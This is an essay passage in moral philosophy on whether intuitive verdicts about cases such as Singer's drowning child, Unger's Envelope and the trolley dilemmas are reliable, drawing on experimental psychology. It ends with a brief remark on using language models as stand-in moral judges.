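In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), prompted by mass suffering in Bengal, Peter Singer argues that if we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable importance, it is wrong not to do so. In his example, you are on your way to give a lecture when you see a small child drowning in a shallow pond. Wading in will muddy your clothes and delay the lecture, but if you walk on, the child will die. Almost everyone thinks it would be appalling to walk on. Singer holds that it makes no difference whether the child is ten yards or ten thousand miles away, and concludes that people in rich countries must do far more for people in poor ones.

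Unger (1996), in *Living High and Letting Die*, accepts the conclusion but concedes that the pond cannot establish it, because another case seems to refute the principle. In the Envelope, UNICEF writes to ask you for $100. You correctly believe that unless you send it, over thirty more children will die soon. You throw the letter away, and they die. Most people say that you did nothing wrong. If P is Singer's principle, then P(Envelope) is "wrong" and J(Envelope) is "not wrong", which makes the case a rejection. (The thirty children depend on Unger's estimate of $3 per life saved, which he admits may be too low.)

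People also act as if they accept this verdict. In 1993 the American committee for UNICEF sent appeals almost every month to more than 450,000 people chosen because they gave more readily than most. Slightly under 1% sent anything in response to each mailing.

Unger pairs the Envelope with a case in which helping requires a much greater sacrifice. In the Vintage Sedan, your one luxury is an old Mercedes whose leather seats you have restored. At a country crossroads, a man with a badly cut leg calls out to you. He isn't about to die, but he will lose the leg unless someone drives him to a hospital fifty miles away. He admits that he cut himself on barbed wire while trespassing to watch birds. You drive off because his blood would ruin the seats and repairs would cost over $5,000, and he loses the leg. Nearly everyone condemns you for driving off.

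By most ordinary standards, refusing to help is worse in the Envelope. Helping would have cost a fiftieth as much and saved more than thirty lives rather than one leg. The injured man was an adult whose own carelessness caused his accident, while the children had done nothing to cause their situation. Unger also asks readers to assume that neither refusal has further bad effects, and that in both cases you refuse only to keep what you own. If both verdicts are right, some other difference between the cases must outweigh the differences in cost, benefit and responsibility.

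### Removing the differences one at a time

Unger looks for that difference by writing new cases that keep most of one story but change a feature. The table lists the main cases and the verdict he says most people reach in each.

| Difference under test | Unger's case | Verdict on refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Physical distance | Bungalow Compound: the UNICEF letter reaches you at your holiday home in Haiti, and some of the children are just over the wall | Not wrong |
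| Physical distance and directness of information | CB Radios: the injured man is ten miles away and asks for help by radio | Wrong |
| Nationality | Long Drive: the injured man is a Bolivian whom you meet in Bolivia | Wrong |
| Number of possible rescuers | Wealthy Drivers: three richer drivers, all nearer, hear the same radio call and refuse | Wrong |
| Emergency | Emergency Envelope: the letter asks for help after a hurricane | Not wrong |
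| Urgency | Super Express Fund: $500 by telephone gets treatment today to a child on the brink of death | Not wrong |
| Making the difference for one child | Special Relations Fund: your $100 will save one particular child | Not wrong |
| Knowing whom you saved | Very Special Relations Fund: the charity will send you the child's name and picture | Not wrong |
| Knowing whom you saved | Vintage Boat: you can see people struggling in the sea, but nobody will ever know which of them you rescued | Wrong |
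| Playing only a small part | Indian Sewer: you need only hold up one side of a grating while someone else climbs down to a drowning child | Wrong |

The verdicts don't follow the features in the left-hand column. People excuse ignoring a child on the other side of a wall but condemn leaving a man ten miles away. They also excuse refusing to give to a fund that would tell them exactly whom they had saved, but condemn keeping a boat in dock when nobody could ever know.

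Some reasons people give for the Envelope verdict don't distinguish the cases. One is that governments ought to deal with child mortality. Unger agrees, but you know that they won't do enough, just as you know in Wealthy Drivers that the other drivers won't help. Another is that saving children now will cause overpopulation later. Unger replies that births fall where fewer children die, and cites the Indian state of Kerala, which was poor even by Indian standards but had low child mortality and fewer than two births per woman. He also imagines someone who leaves the Bolivian to lose his leg because a one-legged man will father fewer children, which nobody would excuse.

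A natural objection is that testing features one at a time can't show that they don't matter together. Nearness and emergency might each be too weak to create a duty but strong enough in combination. Unger's evidence against this is partial. His CB Radios case removes physical nearness and direct perception at the same time, and people still condemn the refusal to help, but he doesn't test the other combinations in the same way. He relies mostly on what he calls general moral common sense, the view that irrelevant features can't add up to a relevant one. That is true if each feature is irrelevant in every setting, but someone who thinks features can matter in combination would deny this.

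Unger says in a footnote that the verdicts come from informally asking students, colleagues and friends. He wanted proper experiments, and a research psychologist at his university offered the project to graduate students, but none of them took it on.

### Conspicuous need

According to Unger, the refusals people condemn all involve a conspicuous need. He defines the conspicuous as what most fully attracts and holds your attention, so a need can be visible without being conspicuous. Most people pass a shabby man lying in plain view on a gloomy New York street without much thought, but a well-dressed man in the same trouble, in a place where nobody expects it, is conspicuous. The need is conspicuous in the Sedan, where someone is screaming and covered in blood, but not in the Envelope, where the children appear as a number in a letter.

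Unger then argues that salience has no moral weight of its own. If you can save either 99 strangers in conspicuous need or 100 in equal but inconspicuous need, you should save the 100. If you can try to save one stranger in conspicuous need with a 90% chance of success, or another in inconspicuous need with a 91% chance, you should try to save the second. These judgments are hard to dispute, but they concern which strangers to help, not whether you must help anyone at a cost to yourself. Someone could hold that a need in front of you gives you less room to put your own interests first, without thinking that the person's life counts for more than a distant stranger's.

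The explanation also needs an independent measure of salience. If the only sign that a need is conspicuous is that people condemn those who ignore it, no judgment could count against the theory. Unger's definition avoids this problem in principle because it is based on attention, and a researcher could record what readers notice and remember. But Unger did not measure attention.

Unger thinks inconspicuous need seems to create a weaker duty because of what he calls futility thinking. When we think of millions of children in danger, whatever we could do seems like almost nothing, and the disaster will go on whether we help or not. We don't think this way about a person whose need is conspicuous, because we think about him instead of the millions. But he is one of the millions too. Driving him to hospital leaves the world with about as many infected legs as before, and the reason to drive him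 is that it saves his leg. The same reason applies to each child whom the $100 would have saved.

Unger's book calls the two ways of handling such clashes Preservationism and Liberationism. Preservationism holds that our verdicts on particular cases are nearly always good evidence of our deepest moral values, so a moral theory has to fit them, however complicated it becomes. Liberationism holds that many verdicts come from psychological tendencies that have nothing to do with those values and often point the other way. On this view, a case like the pond frees us from the misleading impression that a case like the Envelope creates. A Preservationist who considers the Envelope concludes that Singer's principle is false, while a Liberationist suspects that our verdict on the case is unreliable.

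Unger's best evidence against Preservationism comes from adding options to a case. A runaway trolley is about to kill six people. You can do nothing, divert it onto a track where it will kill three, crash a light trolley into it and kill that trolley's two passengers, or use a remote control to send a heavy man on roller skates into its path, killing only him. Most people approve of the last option. When Unger removes the middle two options, leaving a choice between letting six die and using the heavy man to stop the trolley, most people say that using him is wrong. Yet using him kills one person and saves six in both versions. To keep both verdicts, one would have to say that the presence of two options nobody takes makes it permissible to kill him.

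This shows that at least one of the verdicts is unreliable. Unger thinks the longer list lets people see the situation clearly, but a critic could say that it makes them focus on the number of deaths and forget the man on the skates.

### Is it distance after all?

Frances Kamm, whom Unger counts among the philosophers closest to Preservationism, thinks that nearness itself matters morally. She argues for this in her book *Intricate Ethics*, and the lecture notes *Singer vs Kamm on Distance* set out the main steps of her argument. She had already defended ordinary moral distinctions against the suggestion that psychology explains them away in *Moral intuitions, cognitive psychology, and the harming-versus-not-aiding distinction* (Kamm 1998).

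Kamm first makes the two situations as alike as she can. In Near Alone, you are walking past a pond in a foreign country and see many children drowning. You are the only person who can help, and you can save one of them by putting the $500 in your pocket into a machine that operates rescue equipment. Far Alone is the same, except that the pond is in a distant part of the country and you only know about the children. She finds a strong duty to help in the first case and not in the second.

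Unger would say that the near children's need is more salient. Kamm answers that the difference remains when the need is salient in both cases, and that "it is nearness and not salience that gives rise to our intuition". She doesn't think an intuition is enough, though, and looks for a reason distance should matter. People are entitled to give their own interests and projects more weight than an impartial observer would. She suggests that someone who lives from this personal point of view may also acquire a duty to look after what is connected with her, including the area around her and her means of helping. This would explain why a person may spend money on herself while children die far away but may not walk past a child drowning nearby.

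In *Deconfounding Distance Effects in Judgments of Moral Obligation* (2013), the psychologists Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann report five experiments that tested whether salience or distance explains these verdicts. Usually we can help near victims more effectively than far ones, we learn of their trouble more directly, and they are more likely to belong to our own group. The experiments separated these features from distance.

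*Spatial Distance, Availability of Means, and Moral Obligation Judgments* (Nagel and Waldmann, 2013) describes an earlier experiment about a thief who is about to rob someone in a public square. One bystander stands next to the victim and another stands on the far side. When the bystanders had to walk over to warn the victim, participants thought the near one had the stronger obligation. When both could send a text message, so that distance no longer affected their ability to help, participants saw no difference in obligation.

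They also tested Kamm's own pair of cases, Near Alone and Far Alone. As she had said, people felt slightly more obligated in Near Alone, but this was because of how directly the agent learned of the children's suffering. When that was the same in both cases, distance had no effect on the ratings, although the study had considerable statistical power.

Kamm had also claimed that the distance between a victim and a person's means of helping can matter, even if the person is far away. Nagel and Waldmann tested this with 183 British participants. In their scenario, two men, Dave and John, stood some way from a canal where someone was drowning, and each could run to the edge and reach out with a stick. The stick lay either near the victim or next to the man. They varied the chance of success separately, so a stick at the water's edge might be sturdy or brittle, and one that had to be carried there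 might be light or very heavy. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how strongly each man should risk his life to help.

The location of the stick made no difference, whether the same participants compared a near stick with a far one (p = 0.36) or different groups rated them. The chance of success did affect the judgments of participants who compared a good chance with a poor one (d = 0.64). When the two features conflicted, participants judged that the man with the distant but useful stick had a much stronger obligation (d = 0.81).

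A second experiment, with 212 participants, replaced the canal with a £10 donation to sick children in Haiti. The donor's money was in either a Haitian or a British bank, and he had either chosen the Haitian bank himself or used an international bank that moved his money around. Nagel and Waldmann conclude from the two experiments that the nearness of a person's means increases the obligation people assign to him only when it is a sign that he can do more good or is more personally involved.

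In the canal experiment, the chance of success clearly affected judgments when the same person judged both a good chance and a poor one, but it had no significant effect when separate groups each saw only one (p = 0.18). This matters for any search that shows judges one case at a time. Most people would say that the chance of success is relevant to whether someone should risk his life, but a judge who reads a single case may give it no weight because he has nothing to compare it with. The same could happen in the Envelope, where thirty lives may move a reader who sees only that version about as much as three.

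*Singer vs Kamm on Distance* concludes that the experiments undercut both philosophers, because each relied on the claim that distance explains the difference in verdicts. The experiments do more damage to Kamm, whose argument starts from the intuition that nearness creates a stronger duty. Without that intuition, she has a theory of something that people don't seem to believe. She could reply that careful philosophers see what survey participants miss, but the experiments suggest that she overlooked a difference between her own two cases. An argument for Singer's conclusion could simply replace distance with directness. If you are certain that children will die without your help, how you learned this seems no more relevant to your duty than how far away they are.

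Unger thought that directness does not change verdicts, since people condemn the refusal in CB Radios, but Nagel and Waldmann found that it does. The disagreement may be partly about words, because a need that someone learns of directly is also likely to be more conspicuous, and the experiments did not measure attention. The effect of directness was also too small to explain by itself a gap as wide as the one between "very seriously wrong" and "not wrong at all".

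### One child or many

Researchers have done more work on the identifiable-victim effect, which is close to salience. This is the tendency to help one particular person more readily than people who appear only as a number. The best-known experiments are in *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic. Participants who had just earned five dollars read an appeal from Save the Children and could donate some of the money. Some read statistics about hunger in Africa, and others read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and saw her picture. In one of the experiments, people gave an average of $2.38 to Rokia and $1.14 in response to the statistics. Those who received both gave $1.43, so adding the facts about millions of others reduced what people gave to the girl, apparently because it made their help seem futile.

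Later studies have found a smaller effect. A 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. On a yes-or-no question with opinion evenly divided, that would mean about 52% say yes when the victim is identified and 48% when the victim is not. In 2023 Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated two of the 2007 experiments with 1,004 participants and found no effect. They asked about hypothetical donations, and people may be less easily moved when no money changes hands, but a search for counterexamples also uses hypothetical cases.

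These studies measure how much people give, not whether they think giving nothing is wrong, and a person might give more to Rokia while thinking that she had no stronger claim on him. Still, the results make it unlikely that a name and a photograph alone would reverse a verdict. Unger's reports are consistent with this, since people excused refusing the Very Special Relations Fund (though there the picture comes only after the donation). The large difference between the Sedan and the Envelope must come from something stronger than a name and a picture, or from several things together. A voice calling for help and an expectation that you will answer it face to face are obvious candidates, and the donation experiments include neither.

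### Which verdict is the mistake?

If Unger is right that nothing of moral importance separates the Sedan from the Envelope, then at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. Unger says it is the verdict on the Envelope. But salience could cause the difference between the verdicts in two ways. We might overlook a duty that we have because the need is inconspicuous, or see a duty that we don't have because the need is conspicuous.

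The pair therefore threatens two opposite principles. One is Singer's. The other holds that helping strangers is good but always optional.

| | Vintage Sedan | Envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Singer's principle | Wrong to refuse | Wrong to refuse |
| Helping strangers is optional | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| Most people, according to Unger | Wrong | Not wrong |

Each principle has one case in its favor and one against it. If lack of salience hides the duty in the Envelope, we are wrong to reject Singer's principle, and it survives. If salience makes helping in the Sedan seem more obligatory than it is, we are wrong to reject the optional principle, and Singer's principle loses both its best supporting case and its defense against the Envelope.

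Experiments on the pair can't decide between these. As in the earlier arithmetic, the judge's rating is F + B, where F is now how wrong the refusal really is, the same in both cases, and B is the bias from salience or its absence. The difference between his ratings is

J(Sedan) − J(Envelope) = B(Sedan) − B(Envelope),

and F has dropped out. If people rate the Sedan 5 out of 6 for wrongness and the Envelope 2, then F may be 5, with an inconspicuous need hiding three points of wrongness. It may be 2, with a conspicuous need adding three points. Or it may be 3.5, with each verdict wrong by half as much. A larger study would estimate the gap of three points more precisely and leave F where it was. Nor can researchers find a case with no salience to use as a baseline, because every description draws attention to a need to some degree.

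In a footnote, Unger admits that one could logically respond to the puzzle by saying that neither refusal is wrong. He calls the general form of this view Negativism and dismisses it as "repellently implausible", mainly because nearly everyone is surer that it is wrong to leave a child in a pond than that it is permissible to throw away a charity appeal. Most accounts of reflective equilibrium would recommend giving up the verdict we hold less confidently, and this is the best single argument for his side. But salience may affect our confidence as well as our verdicts. If a screaming, bleeding man can make a refusal to help look worse than it is, he can also make us surer that it is wrong.

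Other evidence about the direction has to come from outside the pair. Keith Horton's *Aid and Bias* collects some from experimental psychology. Unger suspects our verdicts because they conflict with demanding moral views that he thinks we already hold. Horton deliberately avoids this starting point and relies on biases that psychologists have tested, taking no side on how much people should give.

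Three of the four biases he describes would favor the lenient verdict. Most of us grew up assuming it is all right to give nothing, and people cling to beliefs they already hold. We are also influenced by what others do, and in bystander experiments, people who saw nobody else helping came to doubt that help was needed. And we want the lenient verdict to be true, because otherwise we would have to give up a good deal of money or think less of ourselves. Rawls excluded the judgments of people who stand to gain from the answer. Readers have more to gain from a lenient verdict on the Envelope, since nearly all of them have thrown away a letter like it and very few have left an injured man at a crossroads.

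The fourth bias is the tendency to give vivid information more weight than dull information, even when the dull information is better evidence. Horton points out that the information we get about distant people's suffering is usually dull, while we can easily picture what we would lose by giving. That too favors leniency. He also mentions that striking news stories about failed aid may lead people to underestimate how much aid agencies achieve. Someone who answers "not wrong" to the Envelope may not believe that $100 would save thirty children, whatever the case stipulates, in which case he would be judging a different situation. A vivid detail can also mislead the judge toward severity, as with the blood in the Sedan.

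Horton says that the existence of these biases doesn't support any conclusion about how much to give. That seems too cautious if most of them push our judgments in the same direction, because a verdict that self-interest, habit and conformity all favor is weaker evidence than one they oppose. But this doesn't tell us how far to revise the verdict. Correcting for the biases might only change it from "not wrong" to "somewhat wrong", well short of Singer's conclusion.

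Unger also points out that George Washington and Thomas Jefferson kept slaves until they died, yet most Americans still regard them as good men. He imagines modern Australians who keep slaves but otherwise behave far better than either man, and finds that people judge the Australians harshly. He infers that we are too lenient about wrongs that were normal in their time, and that our descendants may one day excuse us for letting distant children die. The comparison shows that a common practice can look innocent to those who engage in it. But people have often made the opposite error too, feeling certain that something harmless, such as interracial marriage, was wrong.

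Perhaps neither verdict is a mistake, because the judges are answering different questions. Ignoring a charity's letter takes no particular callousness, but driving away from a man who is begging for help does. A judge who hears "Was this wrong?" as "What kind of person would do this?" can condemn the driver and excuse the other person without contradicting Singer, whose principle is about what we must do. Unger accepts that this difference matters for praise and blame but sets it aside until his last chapter, while his respondents may have taken it into account.

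Or the cases may differ in a way that Unger dismisses too quickly. Appeals keep coming, whereas most people never meet an injured trespasser. Unger imagines someone who has already given a quarter of his income to charity this year, throws away one more appeal letter, and the same day leaves the trespasser at the crossroads. People excuse the first refusal and condemn the second. A defender of both verdicts would say that the letter belongs to a sort of situation in which this person has already done his share. Unger replies that every situation belongs to countless sorts, so the sort can matter only if some feature that defines it matters, and that he has examined the features. But whether a duty will recur without limit is also a feature, and it affects what the duty costs over a lifetime.

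This objection is stronger against Singer's principle than against a weaker one that Unger also formulates. On the weaker principle, it is seriously wrong not to reduce the number of people who die very young when doing so would leave you reasonably well off and very nearly as well off as you have ever been. This still condemns throwing away the first letter, but it stops applying once the donations add up. It doesn't condemn leaving the trespasser, because his life isn't in danger and the repairs cost too much. So fear of an endlessly demanding morality can't justify excusing people who throw away the letter while condemning people who leave the trespasser. That fear would be a reason to be more lenient about leaving the trespasser, since helping him costs more.

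Salience would affect, undetected, a program that searched for counterexamples to Singer's principle. The program would find cases involving letters, funds and distant villages, where people judge that helping is optional. If it instead targeted the principle that helping is optional, it would find cases of people screaming or drowning in ponds. Either list could persuade someone who hadn't seen the other. Running both searches would show that the cases differ mainly in how conspicuous the need is, and that they can't all be genuine counterexamples unless that difference matters morally, but it wouldn't show which list to reject.

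## Vivid, outlandish and very large-scale cases

The blood in Unger's sedan draws a reader's attention to one man's need. Other details can sway a verdict because they make an act feel violent, seem not quite believable, or involve more people than anyone can picture. Some of the best-known counterexamples in moral philosophy contain such details.

### Hands, poles and trapdoors

The principle that we should kill one person whenever that saves five requires killing the one in both Switch and Push, but most people reject it only in Push. *Pushing Moral Buttons* (Greene, Cushman and colleagues, 2009) tested which physical details of Push produce the rejections.

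In their version, the heavy man is a workman with a large backpack on a footbridge over the track, and a bystander called Joe stands right behind him. Joe is too light to stop the trolley himself, and there is no time to remove the man's backpack.

The researchers recruited people in public places in New York and Boston and gave each person one of four versions. Joe pushed the man with his hands, pushed him with a pole, opened a trapdoor under him with a switch right beside him, or opened it with a switch some distance away. Participants said whether Joe's action was morally acceptable and rated it on a nine-point scale. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Advanced Trolleyology and the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2014) gives the share of participants who approved of each version, taken from Joshua Greene's book *Moral Tribes*.

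| How Joe drops the man | Touches him | Is near him | Uses his own strength on him | Average rating | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3.9 | 31% |
| Pole | No | Yes | Yes | 4.2 | 33% |
| Trapdoor, switch nearby | No | Yes | No | 5.1 | 59% |
| Trapdoor, switch far away | No | No | No | 5.0 | 63% |

Touch and distance made no significant difference, but personal force did. Greene and colleagues define personal force as force that the agent's own muscles exert on the victim, either directly or through a rigid object such as a pole. Shooting someone doesn't count because the force comes from an explosion, and the trapdoor doesn't count because the force comes from gravity. Replacing the pole with the nearby switch raised the average rating by one point (d = 0.40), and the majority went from opposing the act to approving of it. A program could therefore get a majority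 to reject the principle by writing a case in which Joe uses a pole instead of a switch.

Personal force seems to matter mainly when the harm is part of the plan. In another experiment, Joe has to cross a narrow footbridge to reach a switch that will divert the trolley, and a man is in his way. The average rating was about 6.3 when Joe runs into the man on his way across and knocks him to his death, and 5.0 when Joe has to push him out of the way first. Two cases without personal force, in which the trolley kills a man on a looped side track, averaged about 5.9.

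*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022) reports that a repetition of the study in 45 countries found an effect of personal force in every cultural cluster, so the effect is not specific to Americans. Evidence that it depends on intention was inconclusive in the Eastern and Southern clusters. If the effect is a mistake, recruiting judges from more countries wouldn't remove it.

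Distance may matter when people can see it. Kara-Yakoubian (2026), in *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas*, describes experiments by Federica Alfeo and colleagues with interactive scenes shown from the agent's point of view. In one, the action was always pulling a lever, and only the visual distance to the victim changed. Participants were less willing to sacrifice a victim who looked closer. Only 46 people took part, so I give this less weight than Greene's result. Still, a search that could use images would have more ways to affect the judge than one limited to text.

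### Is force morally irrelevant?

Greene (2016), in *Solving the Trolley Problem*, argues that we don't normally think personal force matters. If a friend phoned from the tracks to ask whether he should sacrifice one person to save five, we wouldn't ask whether he would have to push the man or could use a switch. Philosophical Disquisitions suggests that this may beg the question slightly, since someone who thinks force matters might well ask. Greene concedes that personal force can matter when judging a person's character, and some judges may be judging character here, as perhaps in the Sedan.

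Still, hardly anyone would defend a principle that forbids the pole but allows the trapdoor. The harder problem, which Unger's pair of cases raised, is to tell which verdict is mistaken. Dale and Gawronski (2022), in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, point out that even if force is irrelevant, we don't know whether people are oversensitive to it in Push or undersensitive to its absence in Switch. A switch may make killing seem more acceptable than it is, in which case the approving verdicts are the mistaken ones.

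The experiments also don't show that the means principle, which forbids killing one person as a means of saving others, is an illusion caused by force. Greene and colleagues reanalysed seven-point ratings of 19 dilemmas from an earlier study. Harming someone as a means lowered the average rating from 4.5 to 2.9 when the agent used personal force, and from 4.3 to 3.6 when he didn't. The second drop was smaller but still significant. Someone who holds the principle could say that force exaggerates a real moral difference.

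Personal force may also make judges care less about the lives saved. Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020), in *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, used a method that separates two reasons for refusing to do harm. It requires dilemmas in pairs. In one, a driver can avoid hitting a mother and child only by swerving into an old woman. In its partner, he can avoid them only by swerving into a group of children, so that swerving does more harm than good. Let r₁ be the share of dilemmas of the first kind in which a person rejects the harm, and r₂ the share of the second kind. The model assumes that she judges by the outcome with probability U and, when she doesn't, rejects the harm anyway with probability D. Then

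r₁ = (1 − U)D and r₂ = U + (1 − U)D,

so U = r₂ − r₁ and D = r₁/(1 − U). A person who rejects the harm in 50% of the first kind and 80% of the second has U = 0.3 and D ≈ 0.71. In Ludwig and colleagues' experiments, personal force raised D and lowered U. If the model is right, a shove not only makes the act more repellent but also takes attention away from the five lives, which are the feature the principle is about.

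### Facts the reader doesn't believe

A popular counterexample to the principle that the best act is always the one with the best results involves a surgeon with five dying patients. Each needs a different organ, and none is available. A healthy man comes in for a check-up, and his organs suit all five. The surgeon can kill him painlessly and make it look like a natural death. In the story, the transplants will work, the man has no family or friends, and nobody will ever find out. Killing him has the best results, so under the principle the surgeon should do it, but nearly everyone says that he shouldn't.

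Defenders of the principle have long suspected that readers don't really accept the stipulations. Suppose a reader can't help thinking there is a one in ten chance that the secret will come out, and that if it does, 50 people will die because they are afraid to go to hospital. The killing then causes five further deaths in expectation, which is more than the net gain of four lives. The principle forbids the killing in the case he imagines, so his judgment that it is wrong doesn't contradict the principle.

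People judging a hypothetical case may not believe what it stipulates. In seven studies with 968 participants, Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues told people explicitly that an action would have a particular outcome (*Certain Outcomes, Uncertain Intuitions*, 2018). Participants still substituted their own estimates of how likely the outcome was, and these influenced their moral judgments. In the fuller report, *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* (2018), they warn that two scenarios meant to differ morally may also differ in how likely their outcomes seem. Intention, for example, may affect verdicts partly by making the outcome seem more or less likely. In *Moral reasoning as probability reasoning*, Shou and Song found that most people could be sensitive to the chances of success in trolley-like dilemmas, including those who had at first refused to do harm.

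Greene and colleagues had the same worry in 2009. They told participants to suspend disbelief and excluded the 31 out of 664 who said they couldn't or wouldn't. Afterwards they asked the others how likely Joe's plan was to turn out as described, worse or better. People who expected worse results found the act less acceptable. The effect of personal force remained after the researchers adjusted for these estimates, so disbelief can't easily explain it. They add that people may have made up their estimates afterwards to justify their verdicts, in which case the estimates would show little about what caused the verdicts.

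Disbelief is unlikely to account for all the rejections in the surgeon's case either. Many philosophers who understand the stipulations, and say they accept them, still think the killing is wrong. But judges who fully accept them may be rare. Comprehension questions wouldn't identify these judges, because a reader can correctly answer that nobody in the story will find out and still imagine the scandal. A search that rewards rejections will tend to favor stories whose benefits are hard to believe, since a judge who discounts the benefits has one more reason to reject the principle.

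### More people than anyone can picture

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asks us to compare two possible populations. In A, ten billion people all have wonderful lives. In Z, a vastly larger number of people have lives barely worth living, with slightly more good in them than bad. Parfit later suggested that such a life might contain nothing good except muzak and potatoes.

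The total principle says that, other things being equal, a population with more total welfare is better. If A has ten billion people with 100 units of welfare each, its total is a trillion units. Z, where each person has one unit, is then better if it has more than a trillion people. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and many philosophers think it refutes the total principle.

The British philosopher John Broome argues in *Weighing Lives* (2004) that we have no reason to trust anyone's intuitions about numbers this large, because even the best philosophers have no intuitive grasp of tens of billions of people. The American philosopher Michael Huemer gives several reasons in "In Defence of Repugnance" (2008) for distrusting the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion. Readers may ask themselves which population they would rather belong to instead of which is better. A billion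 and a trillion feel much the same, so the larger population's advantage in numbers hardly registers. People are bad at adding up many tiny amounts. They may also picture a life barely worth living as a miserable one, which by definition it isn't.

Experiments support parts of this. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to prevent birds from dying in oil ponds. On average, people offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. A hundredfold increase in the number of birds made almost no difference, although the question was about money rather than right and wrong. In experiments that Lucius Caviola and colleagues published in 2022, participants cared about a population's average welfare as well as its total. They even judged it better to add people who suffered to a world whose inhabitants suffered even more,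 because this raised the average. Prompting participants to reflect strengthened their preference for the population with the better total. Few people would defend adding the suffering people on reflection, so quick judgments about populations can be badly wrong.

Parfit anticipated the complaint that nobody can imagine Z. He says we can imagine a life that is barely worth living, and we can imagine many people with such lives. To imagine Z, we need only imagine that there are very many of them. That seems enough to understand the case, but Broome doubts that someone who understands it can also feel how much the numbers matter.

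Testing the total principle with smaller numbers would partly separate these explanations. If a wonderful life is worth 100 units and a drab one is worth one unit, the principle prefers a village of 1,001 people with drab lives to a group of ten with wonderful ones. A village is easy to picture, so if people still reject the principle, the difficulty of grasping trillions can't be the whole reason. They might still be imagining the drab lives as worse than they are, or asking themselves where they would rather live.

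Broome's doubts alone wouldn't support the total principle, since a verdict we can't trust is no evidence either way. But Huemer also has an argument for the Repugnant Conclusion that doesn't rely on a verdict about Z. Making everyone in A slightly better off and adding some people whose lives are worth living seems an improvement. Then changing this larger population so that welfare is equal and both the total and the average are higher also seems an improvement. If the number and welfare of the added people are chosen suitably, these two steps lead from A to Z. So if both steps are improvements and "better than" is transitive, Z is better than A. Anyone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion has to deny that one of the steps is an improvement or that "better than" is transitive, and most people find each of these claims hard to give up.

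### Intuition pumps and their defenders

The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" in 1980 for a story that leads its audience to a conclusion by producing an intuition. He was criticizing John Searle's story about a man who answers questions in a language he doesn't know by following a rulebook, which Searle used to argue that running a program is not enough for understanding. Dennett argues that the story discourages readers from thinking about the memory and knowledge of the world that a program would need to answer the questions. He says readers who imagined all of that would be less sure that nothing in the system understands the questions.

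Whoever writes such a story only has to choose a description that keeps the awkward part out of mind. It takes three words to call the lives in Z "barely worth living", and much longer to describe the small pleasures of a trillion people. Dennett doesn't object to all intuition pumps, since a good one helps readers see the important features of a problem without getting lost in the details. But the person who decides which features are important has often already taken a side. The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* applies the term "intuition pump" to the dilemmas with which Philippa Foot began this literature in 1967.

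Philosophers who use strange cases reply that ordinary life seldom separates the features they want to study. Killing someone nearly always makes things worse overall, so everyday cases can't show whether killing is wrong because of its results or for some other reason. The surgeon's case separates killing from bad results. Frances Kamm defends artificial cases on these grounds, arguing that to compare the importance of two factors we need cases that contain only those two, which real life seldom provides. Parfit likewise thinks we shouldn't ignore our reaction to a case just because it is impossible in practice, since the reaction can reveal beliefs that ordinary cases never bring out.

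I find this persuasive as a reason for writing such cases, but it leaves open how good the verdicts are. A physicist who removes friction from an experiment can measure what happens next with an instrument that works just as well without friction. A moral judge may not work just as well far from the situations he knows. Physical intuition has this problem. Butterfill, in *Tentative Resolution*, points out that such intuitions are reliable only within limits. People without training, for instance, reliably judge that a ball shot out of a spiral tube will keep moving in a spiral. (It goes straight.)

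### Why a search drifts towards such cases

Greene thinks moral reactions have a similar limit. He favors a theory that our gut feelings about a type of action depend on how such actions have turned out before, even when we know this one will turn out differently. In one experiment he cites, people reacted badly to firing a fake gun at someone. Shoving people off high places has an even worse record, so the reaction to Push may be a sound lesson applied to a case where it fails. According to Dale and Gawronski, he therefore trusts gut feelings least on problems with which we have inadequate evolutionary, cultural or personal experience, including trolley problems.

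Greene adds that we should then rely on reasoning, which he thinks favors saving more lives. Dale and Gawronski dispute this. Someone who approves of pulling the lever in Switch might approve even if it saved only one person, in which case they aren't comparing the number of deaths. Someone who refuses to push the man may simply prefer to do nothing. But one can reject Greene's trust in reasoning and still share his doubts about gut feelings.

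If judges err more on unfamiliar cases, feedback will quickly lead a program to those cases. Suppose a judge rejects a principle on 1% of everyday cases and 10% of outlandish ones, and one in ten cases in the first round is outlandish. Just over half of the rejections will then come from outlandish cases. If the program writes the next round in the same proportions as its list of rejections, outlandish cases will make up 92% of that round's rejections and 99% of the following round's. This happens even if the program isn't built to favor outlandish cases, because the odds that a rejection comes from one grow tenfold each round.

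The supply of such cases is also unlimited, because a writer can always add another zero to a population or stipulate another coincidence. A program that has run out of plausible stories can keep finding new rejections for as long as someone pays for the verdicts. The largest errors probably lie among these cases too. If so, searching harder ends up selecting mostly for bias, as in the earlier arithmetic.

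Principles may also be wrong more often about outlandish cases, since the people who wrote them were thinking of ordinary ones. If the judge rejects a principle's verdicts ten times as often in outlandish cases, that could mean that the judge is ten times less reliable there, or that the principle fails ten times as often. Restricting the search to everyday situations would stop the drift, but it would also exclude the surgeon case, which remains one of the strongest objections to judging acts only by their results.

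## Language models as stand-ins for human moral verdicts

People's verdicts are slow and expensive to collect, which limits how many cases a program can test. A language model answers almost at once and costs very little. For *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) collected 6,570 moral verdicts, each with a short justification, from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini for about $3. One person spending a minute on each verdict would have needed about 110 hours. Anyone who wants to test thousands of cases in an afternoon will therefore use a stand-in judge, a language model whose verdicts replace or predict people's.

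When a language model stands in for human judges, its verdict on a case may differ from the one most people would give, which may itself differ from the correct verdict, assuming there is one. We can detect a difference between the model and most people by asking people. But if the model and most people agree on a wrong verdict, asking people will only seem to confirm it.

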